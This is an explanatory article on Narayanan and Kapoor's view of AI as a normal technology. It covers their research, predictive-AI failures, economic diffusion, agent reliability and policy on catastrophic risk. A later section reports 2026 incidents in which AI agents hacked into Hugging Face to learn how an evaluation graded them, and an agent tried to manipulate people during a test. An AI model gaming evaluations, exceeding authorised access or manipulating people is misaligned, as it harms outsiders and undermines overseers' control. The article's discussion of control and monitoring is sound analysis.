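# Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and the View of AI as Normal Technology

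## Who Narayanan and Kapoor are, and how they came to this view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists who hold that artificial intelligence is a "normal technology". By this they mean that it will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and will remain a tool under human control. They set out this position in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. A normal technology can still be a major one, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. Both are general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies that most of the economy comes to use. Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as something like a separate species that will determine its own future.

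The essay describes present AI, predicts its foreseeable future and advises on how to treat it. Narayanan and Kapoor present their prediction as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

Much of the debate concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the concept incoherent as people usually define it. Forecasts that it will arrive soon often rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so each improvement could speed up the next. Alignment is the work of making an AI system act as its developers and users intend.

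### The two careers and the Princeton center

Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy. He held both posts in July 2026, according to the notice for *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his invited talk at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

Narayanan's early work was on privacy. Companies and agencies often release data about people after removing the names, and his doctoral research at the University of Texas at Austin showed how little protection this can give. With Vitaly Shmatikov, he matched supposedly anonymous Netflix film ratings to public reviews on IMDb. At Princeton he led the Web Transparency and Accountability Project, which used automated browsers to visit websites in bulk and record which companies were tracking visitors. Rouse (2023), in *Tech privacy expert Arvind Narayanan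 to lead Center for Information Technology Policy*, also lists work on surveillance by smart televisions and a 2019 study that searched more than 50,000 web pages for "dark patterns", designs that steer users into decisions they might not otherwise make.

Narayanan also co-wrote two textbooks, one on Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies and one on fairness in machine learning. More than 150 courses have used the Bitcoin book and its online course, according to Princeton University. The fairness book relates to another strand of his research, which was among the first to show that machine-learning systems absorb cultural stereotypes from the text they learn from. In most of this work, an outsider measures what a system does and compares the result with what its makers claim or assume.

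The Princeton center dates from 2005, and the university's engineering school and its school of public and international affairs run it jointly. The computer scientist Ed Felten was its founding director, and Narayanan became director in July 2023. Technologists and social scientists at the center work together to study how digital technology affects society and to bring that research into policy. The center runs a technology policy clinic, an undergraduate certificate and a summer internship programme for students who want to work on technology in the public interest. It also funds visiting fellows, who work on platforms and digital infrastructure, data science and AI, or privacy and security (CITP, 2025). In the call for 2026–27 fellows, Narayanan sought postdoctoral researchers to analyse AI's medium-term effects "from a normal technology perspective", preferably with training in economics,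 political science or another social science. The view is not the center's official position, and in the same call his colleagues recruited for work on network security, AI and labour, and aligning AI with human values.

Kapoor worked on AI at Facebook, Columbia University and EPFL, a Swiss technical university, before becoming Narayanan's doctoral student. His research covers how to test AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), how much AI developers disclose about their models, and what happens when developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He held a fellowship that is Princeton's highest honour for a graduate student, and completed his doctorate in July 2026. He will join the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley, as an assistant professor in July 2027.

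### From a talk to "AI Snake Oil"

The collaboration both are best known for grew out of a talk Narayanan gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2019. In the slides, titled *How to recognize AI snake oil*, he argued that much of what companies were selling as AI "does not and cannot work". His first example was software sold as a way to judge a job applicant's personality and suitability from a 30-second video. The vendors said it relied on body language and speech patterns and ignored what the applicant said. Narayanan called it "an elaborate random number generator" and noted that millions of applicants had been assessed this way.

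In the talk, Narayanan granted that AI was making real and fast progress in perception tasks, such as recognising faces or transcribing speech. He considered automated judgement, such as filtering spam or hate speech, imperfect but improving. He criticised the use of AI to predict social outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or how well an applicant will do in a job. He claimed that AI is not substantially better at this than a person adding up points for a few known facts.

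The main evidence came from the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that the Princeton sociologist Matthew Salganik, a former director of the center, organised with colleagues. Researchers received data on more than 4,000 families, with nearly 13,000 variables per family, and tried to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades or whether a family would be evicted. The best machine-learning entries did only slightly better than a simple regression on four variables. A 2019 blog post, *How to detect AI snake oil*, praised the slides but said the talk would have been better with more than one example.

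Narayanan put the slides online on 19 November 2019. Readers downloaded them tens of thousands of times, and his Twitter posts about them drew two million views. He and Kapoor later offered an explanation for this response in *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project*, the post announcing their book in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that many people already doubted the AI products around them but lacked the vocabulary or authority to question them, and a computer science professor had now done so in public.

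The newsletter, at first also called *AI Snake Oil*, applied the same scrutiny to the news, questioning bad news about AI as well as hype. In July 2023, a study seemed to confirm that ChatGPT was getting "dumber". Narayanan and Kapoor quickly explained that people had grossly oversimplified the findings, according to Semafor's *The Princeton researchers calling out AI snake oil*.

That September, TIME put both men on the TIME100 AI, its first list of the hundred most influential people in AI. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) includes company heads such as Sam Altman of OpenAI alongside officials, researchers and artists. Princeton University's *TIME magazine's TIME100 artificial intelligence list honors six Princetonians* (2023) quotes the magazine's editor-in-chief, Sam Jacobs, describing the group as "a map of the relationships and power centers driving the development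 of AI". Narayanan and Kapoor took the listing as recognition of their newsletter.

### Predictive and generative AI

*AI Snake Oil*, the book that followed (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), begins with an imaginary world in which the only word for any means of transport is "vehicle". People there argue over whether vehicles are good for the environment without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "AI" causes the same confusion. A chatbot has little in common with the program a bank uses to assess loan applications in how it works, who uses it or how it fails.

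Their main distinction is therefore between generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and predictive AI, which forecasts what people will do so that organisations can make decisions about them. They accept that generative AI is a real advance, despite its faults and misuses. They are much harsher about predictive AI. In the extract included in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI*, they argue that it "not only does not work today but will likely never work", because human behaviour is inherently difficult to predict.

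The second half of that claim goes further than the evidence from the 2019 talk. The Fragile Families Challenge showed that thousands of variables and many skilled teams added little to a four-variable model, but it could not show that other data or later methods would also add little. People can also disagree about what "work" means. An insurer with a million customers may profit from a score that is slightly better than chance, but an equally weak score is a poor reason to keep a defendant in jail. Narayanan and Kapoor care most about decisions of the second kind. They and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their future, including predicting criminal risk and child maltreatment.

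### A sepsis alarm and the problem of leakage

A predictive model can look accurate and still fail, as a hospital tool for predicting sepsis did. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics improve a patient's chances. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, sold hospitals a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. Andrew Wong and colleagues independently tested it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital system and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021.

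Wong and colleagues' sample covered 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model caught 843 of these cases and missed 1,709, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays in total, and only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without sepsis 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Epic's documentation had reported between 76% and 83% for this measure.

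In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure to an input that recorded whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics for sepsis already suspects sepsis. This input made the predictions look good in Epic's historical data because it contained information about the outcome the model was supposed to predict. On a ward, an alert that depends on the doctor's suspicion comes too late to be much use. The Michigan figures fit this account. The model flagged only 183 sepsis patients (7% of all those with sepsis) who had not received timely antibiotics, the patients for whom a warning matters most.

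Statisticians call this kind of error data leakage. Information that would not be available at the time of prediction slips into the data used to build or test a model, which makes its measured accuracy too high. For *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (*Patterns*, 2023), Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reviews in which researchers had reported leakage in their own disciplines. The reviews covered 294 affected papers across 17 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies on predicting civil wars in which complex machine-learning models had seemed to beat logistic regression, an older method, by a wide margin. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the errors.

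Somebody had already found a fault in each of the 294 papers, so the number does not indicate what share of all machine-learning research is unsound. The papers do show that the same mistake recurs in fields that have little contact with one another. Neither the sepsis case nor the leakage case proves that human behaviour is unpredictable, because sepsis is a process in the body and leakage is an error that careful researchers can avoid. Narayanan and Kapoor carried a more general lesson into their later work, that a good score in a developer's test is weak evidence of how a system will perform in use.

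### From present failures to the medium term

The book and the early newsletter dealt mostly with AI products that people were already using. The April 2025 essay supposes that AI will become far more advanced, and examines how fast it would then change the economy and who would control it. Examples of products that do not work cannot answer these questions, so the essay draws on the history of earlier technologies and on how organisations adopt them.

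Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their essay's impact "caught us off guard" and that it had quickly become the most influential thing either of them had done. They decided to spend more of their time on AI's medium-term future and, in September 2025, renamed their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* to match. The newsletter had more than 30,000 readers at one point under its old name and now has over 90,000. They also announced that they would expand the essay into a book, which they planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027.

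The same piece tried to clear up misunderstandings, some of which Narayanan and Kapoor blamed on their title. They wrote that in an ideal world they would have called the essay "AI as Technology", but they feared that this would not convey their opposition to treating AI as an exception to history. They also addressed readers who had adopted their view because GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, had disappointed them. These readers may not have understood the thesis, which does not depend on slow AI progress. Its core is that a long chain of steps separates a more capable AI from any effect on society, and that people can intervene along the way. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this would hold even if AI began to improve its own capabilities.

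On 10 November 2026 they took the programme beyond the university by announcing a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), with Rishi Bommasani, an AI policy researcher who had worked at Stanford. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say it will study the pace of AI progress (including the prospects of recursive self-improvement), what slows AI's spread, and how institutions should change. The founders expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They regard alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences, and they want far more work on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

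## Why they expect AI's effects to take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow economic effects even from very capable AI, because they distinguish what an AI system can do from what an economy does with it. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan compared AI's importance to that of the Industrial Revolution and said "normal" did not mean mundane, like a hammer or a toothbrush. It does not mean predictable either, since cars and social media had effects that nobody could have worked out from the technology alone. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is already producing similar surprises, such as AI companions and the delusions that flattering chatbots can feed.

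### Four stages and what slows each one

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages by which a technology comes to affect the economy. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and firms, habits and laws change to suit the technology.

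Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is compatible with fast invention, because they think AI's benefits and harms come mainly from its use. But they think progress is limited where it requires knowledge that nobody has yet. For example, testing a drug or an economic policy requires experiments on people, and clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years.

Innovation is slower when mistakes can cause harm. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within a few hours, and its lost games harmed nobody. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better technology allows driving in more realistic conditions, which produces data for improving the technology further. This took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand driving in each round. Many other products face a milder version of this problem. Much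 of what an organisation knows is not written down, so developers may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm.

Adoption depends on people changing their habits, which takes time even when a product is free and instantly available. It is slowest where errors can cause serious harm. Most of the roughly 50 uses of prediction that Narayanan and Kapoor catalogued, such as assessing criminal risk, still rely on decades-old statistical methods and a handful of inputs. They attribute this largely to safety concerns. Their earlier work suggests another reason. The Fragile Families Challenge found that complex models barely improved on simple ones, so an agency that ignores a newer method may just have little to gain from it.

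Their main example of diffusion is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through belts and gears. At first, owners replaced only the engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came when they used electricity to put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around the production line. Workers then needed more autonomy and different training, and firms had to hire differently. Citing the economic historian Paul A. David, Narayanan and Kapoor say that nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central power station and clear gains in productivity.

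The comparison is inexact because factory owners had to replace machinery and sometimes buildings, whereas a firm can subscribe to an AI service in minutes. The history gives good reason to expect a delay while organisations change, but it does not show that the delay will again last 40 years. Data on AI cannot yet settle how long it will last either. Narayanan says the last stage, which he calls adaptation, has not really started, even in software engineering.

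### How much people use AI at work

"AI as Normal Technology" cites a survey finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed about 5,000 people for that study, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. They calculated that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which only 20% of adults had adopted after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a computer cost far more to try, and that most people used generative AI only occasionally.

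Bick and colleagues estimated that AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of all work hours. They then assumed that workers were 25% more productive on the tasks AI helped with, the median result of five randomised experiments. Multiplying the two gives a gain in labour productivity of between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. The economists cautioned that results from small experiments may not carry over to the whole economy.

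They have kept repeating the survey, and their estimates for 2024 are now higher. In the published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), the range for assisted work hours is 1% to 7%. The current series, Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), puts use among adults in August 2024 at 44.6%. The table combines that series with work figures from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

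| Measure (United States) | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Employed adults who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which it assists | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saves | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The time savings are workers' own estimates, and saved hours raise productivity only if people use them for more work. Even so, 2.2% is about two and a half times the top of the essay's range.

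The share of work hours assisted by AI would reach half in about 35 years if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year, but in between eight and nine years if it kept growing at the same proportional rate. The data cover less than two years, which is too short a period to show which path is more likely.

The same economists describe adoption as "widespread but shallow" in the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But when the economists looked at individual tasks, such as preparing research reports, they found fewer than 3% in which more than half of the people doing the task used AI. Medical secretaries handle sensitive records, and only 17% of them use AI, compared with the 61% that a common measure of exposure to AI predicts. Workers with at least six months' experience of AI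 use it for more of their tasks. This fits the view that learning takes time, but it also suggests that use will deepen as more people gain experience.

Organisations appear to lag behind their employees in adopting AI. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of workers were using generative AI for their jobs in November. The figures come from different surveys, but the four-stage model would predict a gap of this kind.

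### Why test scores can mislead

People who forecast sudden economic change often cite AI's scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Narayanan and Kapoor object that these tests lack construct validity, meaning they do not measure what people take them to measure. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4, which reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers. The exam gives more weight to knowledge of the law, which a language model can retrieve from its training, than to practical skills that are hard to test in a standard format.

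This mismatch tends to make AI look more useful than it is. A test is easiest to mark when each question has one right answer, as in sorting legal requests by area of law. Preparing a court filing is much harder to score because it involves strategy, on which good lawyers can disagree, but automating that work would change the profession much more.

Forecasts can have the same problem. On the prediction site Metaculus, forecasters gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam answers in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have developers build a product and test it with professionals in realistic conditions. In April 2025 they said that such studies generally found modest benefits, with AI mostly helping workers and seldom replacing them. Their objection shows that an exam score is poor evidence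 that a model can do a job, though the model may still be able to do it.

### Accuracy and reliability

Even a realistic test can fail to show how consistently an AI agent performs. In the keynote, Narayanan gave the example of an agent that is "70% accurate". It might always solve the same 70 tasks out of 100 and always fail the other 30, in which case a company could safely give it those 70. Or it might have a 70% chance of success on every task, in which case it would succeed on all five of five attempts at a task only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two cases.

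*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell them apart. The researchers run each task several times, find the share of successful runs, *p*, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks to get the agent's outcome consistency. It equals 1 if every task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds half the time. The first agent in Narayanan's example would score 1, and the second, with enough runs, would score 0.16.

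This is one of twelve measures, which the paper groups into four dimensions:

- **Consistency** is whether repeated runs give the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
- **Robustness** is whether the agent still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user rewords the request.
- **Predictability** is whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
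- **Safety** is how often the agent breaks the rules of its task, and how much harm this does.

The overall score is the average of the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web research and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. The models attempted each task five times, and again with five rewordings and with deliberate tool failures.

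Accuracy rose sharply over these roughly 24 months, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points, according to Narayanan. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Most agents handled technical faults well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request. Newer models improved more on other dimensions. They judged their own chances of success more accurately and broke fewer rules.

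The study used only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and more capable models have come out since. Rabanser and colleagues also discuss the objection that enough capability would make measuring reliability redundant. Their formula partly supports this, since an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on average must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.96. Consistency is therefore a separate problem mainly for agents that still fail fairly often. It also matters less when someone checks the work. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its output, but it is a bad choice for issuing refunds unsupervised.

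### What happened to software engineers

Software engineering is a good test of the whole argument because AI is especially capable there, programmers adopted it quickly, and few regulations limit its use. Narayanan and his co-authors divide the work into three layers in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and deliver a product that they have tested and will answer for. AI has greatly reduced the work of writing code, but the other two layers still require people to understand the customer and the code, and to take responsibility for the result.

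Software developers spend only part of their time writing code, with estimates ranging from 9% to 61%. In research on 100,000 developers, AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. Narayanan and his co-authors expect cheaper software to increase demand for it, and perhaps for the engineers who make it. They accept that workers who only write code are more exposed, though those jobs had been shrinking for years before AI agents arrived.

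They also looked at companies that had linked layoffs to AI, and in every case found another explanation. Block, a payments company, announced 4,000 job cuts in February 2026 and cited AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was short of money. New York State asks companies that report mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a reason. By late May 2026 only one company had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers.

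Those filings are weaker evidence than they look, because companies fill in the form themselves and, as the essay notes, AI affects employment mainly through slower hiring, which layoff notices don't record. The essay also cites Federal Reserve economists who estimate that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. That is a substantial effect for a technology still early in its diffusion, although the method doesn't count engineers who left to work for themselves.

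### Paid projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than an exam to the realistic test that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. The projects include product design, architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

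When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, though models were steadily improving. That result is more than a year old, and in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reports further improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, so the 2.5% figure is a poor guide to current agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could not dismiss a high score on the index as they dismiss the bar exam result, because the index tests many kinds of paid work and people judge the results.

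The index leaves out much of what Narayanan and Kapoor consider hard to automate. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to people, and every brief contains enough information to finish the job. Someone has already decided what to make, and evaluators check the results, so the index mostly measures execution. Fast progress on execution would fit the three-layer account. But many freelancers earn their living by executing other people's briefs, so that progress could hurt them even if the account is right.

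### Signs in employment figures

Effects on employment are harder to isolate. White-collar employment in the United States was 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend in November 2026, according to research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Irwin and Brown (2026) describe in *1m+ missing jobs*. The researchers found that companies were hiring fewer people, not laying more off. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

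The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had reorganised around AI, which supports their explanation. Hiring may also be recovering. Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026) reports that professional and business services added about 70,000 jobs in October 2026, though a single month is weak evidence. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared industries in Europe and the United States in *Mind the Gap*, and found faster productivity growth where more workers used AI, but no clear link to changes in employment.

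Narayanan and Kapoor have not been consistent about translators' employment. In the April 2025 essay, they named translators among the few groups that had suffered substantial job losses, but in the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that translators' employment had stayed more or less stable.

Call centers provide clearer evidence of decline. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported in October 2026 that worldwide call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, but in none of the 62 before that. In middle-income countries, call centers used to grow in step with other office work, but after ChatGPT's release they stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. About half of the workers there who leave go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually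 for less pay.

Worldwide, call center employment has fallen by about 2% a year since its peak, which is gradual for work that chatbots can partly do, although the steepest fall yet came in the latest quarter. In the Philippines, the outsourcing industry, which runs call centers and does other office work for foreign companies, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still expanding, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

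## What they say about catastrophic risk and what governments should do

Slow diffusion does little to protect against people who want to do harm with AI, because they do not have to wait for organisations to change. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, so their case on safety depends on a separate argument about how AI systems could gain power.

### Capability and power

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They describe the fear of losing control in three steps: AI systems become more capable, they gain power as a result, and people then lose control of them. They expect capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, which leaves two ways to prevent a loss of control. People can keep capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, or they can try to ensure that powerful systems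 still behave well.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can limit the power of even very capable AI systems, and they have little faith in alignment as the main safeguard. Those who expect superintelligence, by contrast, tend to think nobody could keep power from it, so they concentrate on alignment.

Narayanan and Kapoor reason from human history. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and doubt that it will be meaningfully more capable than those people. Their predictions about forecasting and persuasion rest on the same idea. Narayanan's interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (9 October 2026), is named for this distinction between intelligence and power. Klein asked him to explain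 why AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for their history to be a useful guide.

Narayanan and Kapoor would limit the power of AI systems through engineering controls such as audits before release, monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, and circuit breakers that halt it at a preset limit. These controls fall between two extremes that they reject: leaving safety decisions to the model, and having a person approve every action. If a person had to approve every action, they expect that the person would stop checking carefully or the company would lose out to a less careful competitor. They also borrow the principle of "least privilege" from cybersecurity, under which a system gets only the access its task requires.

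All this depends on companies wanting to keep control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think they usually will, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and they want regulation to cover the cases where this incentive is too weak. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads the industry, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Their counterexample is social media, where companies competed to make their feeds more dependent on recommendation algorithms and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm back to a product.

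Rivalry between countries could also weaken these restraints. In the Capitalisn't episode *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI with Arvind Narayanan*, Narayanan agreed that this was a worry and called talk of a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI "deeply misguided". In their essay, he and Kapoor argue that countries have little reason to race towards careless deployment, since the accidents would happen mostly at home. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race, rather than to nuclear weapons. But the essay leaves out military AI, where the pressure to hand over power quickly may be greatest.

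### Defending against misuse outside the model

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this an inherently weak defence because a model often has too little information to determine what a request is for. They give the example of phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to get into a company's systems. The attacker might ask a model to write a persuasive message, and a marketer might ask for much the same thing. The model can deny the attacker help only by also refusing the marketer, which makes it less useful. More information about the user would help it distinguish the two, but providing that personal information would violate the principle of least privilege, which limits a system to the access it needs, and would expose the information to theft.

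Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences where attacks arrive. Email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training already protect against human phishers, and companies can strengthen them against phishers who use AI. They still think alignment is useful for reducing biased or harmful output and slowing down casual attackers.

Phishing is a favourable example for Narayanan and Kapoor because companies have spent decades building defences against it, and most can survive an occasional failure. A model's refusals matter more where outside defences are weak or a single successful attack would be a disaster, even if determined attackers can sometimes get around the refusals.

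### Why they call catastrophic misalignment speculative

In a misalignment catastrophe, an AI system would act against the intentions of its developer or user, whereas misuse requires a person with bad intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor call misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, using "speculative" in a specific sense.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. Such a risk is like that of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and the 2% reflected only what astronomers had yet to measure. Further observations settled the question. By contrast, if an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, most of the uncertainty is about events that have not happened yet,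 and more observation will not remove much of it.

Calling a risk speculative does not mean that it is small or that it is too early to respond. Astronomers tracked the asteroid 2024 YR4 because a 2% chance of impact was worth taking seriously. Unlike the asteroid's path, which astronomers did not change by measuring it, the danger from AI depends partly on what developers decide to build.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe, mainly because they think organisations would notice the problem first. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI pursues the goal of making paperclips so literally that it takes over the world's resources. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They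 argue that a system has to behave well in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones.

A deceptive system could pass those early trials and misbehave later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call it an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception, and defences outside the model would still limit the damage.

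### What the 2026 incidents show about early trials

Events in 2026 tested the claim that dangerous systems would fail early, while little was at stake. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the security think tank IST, describes three incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke through the limits set for them and took actions against real systems that nobody had specifically authorised. In one incident, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude tried to manipulate people during a test that the UK AI Security Institute had permitted. In the most prominent case, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

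These incidents expose two weaknesses in the paperclip example. First, the trials harmed outsiders, so tests meant to be low-stakes were not always low-stakes. Second, the agents got access to Hugging Face by hacking, not as a reward for good behaviour, and hacking lets a capable system gain power without anyone's permission.

Many security experts thought "rogue" was the wrong word for the Hugging Face break-in. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, "It's not gone rogue. Its way out of it was to cheat, basically." Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the labs' faulty test environments and argues that cybersecurity standards that were already several years old would have prevented the failures. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, warns that self-serving hype about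 the breach leads regulators toward the wrong fixes.

Kapoor and Narayanan published their own response, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, on 14 September 2026. They agree that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But they do not think old security methods will be enough as agents improve. They call for more research on control, for usable tools, and for changes inside companies to make sure staff adopt those tools. They think further spending on control will achieve more than further spending on alignment, and they want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do.

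Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their original essay paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, because they expected harm to come mainly from widespread use. They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as cybersecurity, while remaining weak in others.

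Even so, they think the incidents support their expectation of gradual change. The public learned of the agents' behaviour, and reacted fiercely, while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. That is a fair reading, but people who fear a catastrophe also expect smaller failures first. The incidents would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view more clearly if companies fixed the causes before agents got better at hiding their behaviour.

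### The case against probabilities of extinction

Many people who worry about AI catastrophe estimate its probability and use that estimate to compare policies. If an outcome has a value of *U* and a 10% chance of happening, a policymaker can treat it as a guaranteed outcome worth 0.1 × *U*. The policymaker can then add up these values for each policy to find the one with the highest expected benefit.

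Narayanan and Kapoor argue that expected-loss calculations for human extinction from AI fail because nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability. Car insurers can use records of past accidents, and poker players can work out the odds from the rules of the game. For AI extinction risk, there are no similar past events and no precise model, so estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. If one forecaster puts the risk at 0.1% and another at 10%, the expected loss differs a hundredfold, and the same calculation could justify doing almost nothing or restricting the whole industry. A July 2024 essay on this subject in their newsletter is subtitled "How speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification".

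The other numbers are no more certain. Nobody can reliably measure the benefits that society would lose by restricting AI, and the restrictions might increase the danger. The value of *U* also depends on moral beliefs, such as whether extinction is worse because it would prevent all future lives. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that people with different values can accept and that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

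Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of numerical risk estimates is persuasive, but policymakers still have to judge the danger, because declining to restrict AI also implies that it is low enough to accept. Their median forecast leaves open how likely the much worse outcomes are, which matters most for catastrophic risk. They therefore look for policies that help whether the danger is high or low.

### Reducing uncertainty and building resilience

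Narayanan and Kapoor first recommend that governments learn more, including by funding research on questions such as how criminals and other attackers use AI, which researchers know very little about. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, relies on news reports, so it includes only what journalists choose to cover. Regulation may be needed to get better information from companies. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to consider how each policy affects the available evidence. For example, outside researchers can study open-weight models more easily, but a company can more easily monitor how people use a model kept on its own servers.

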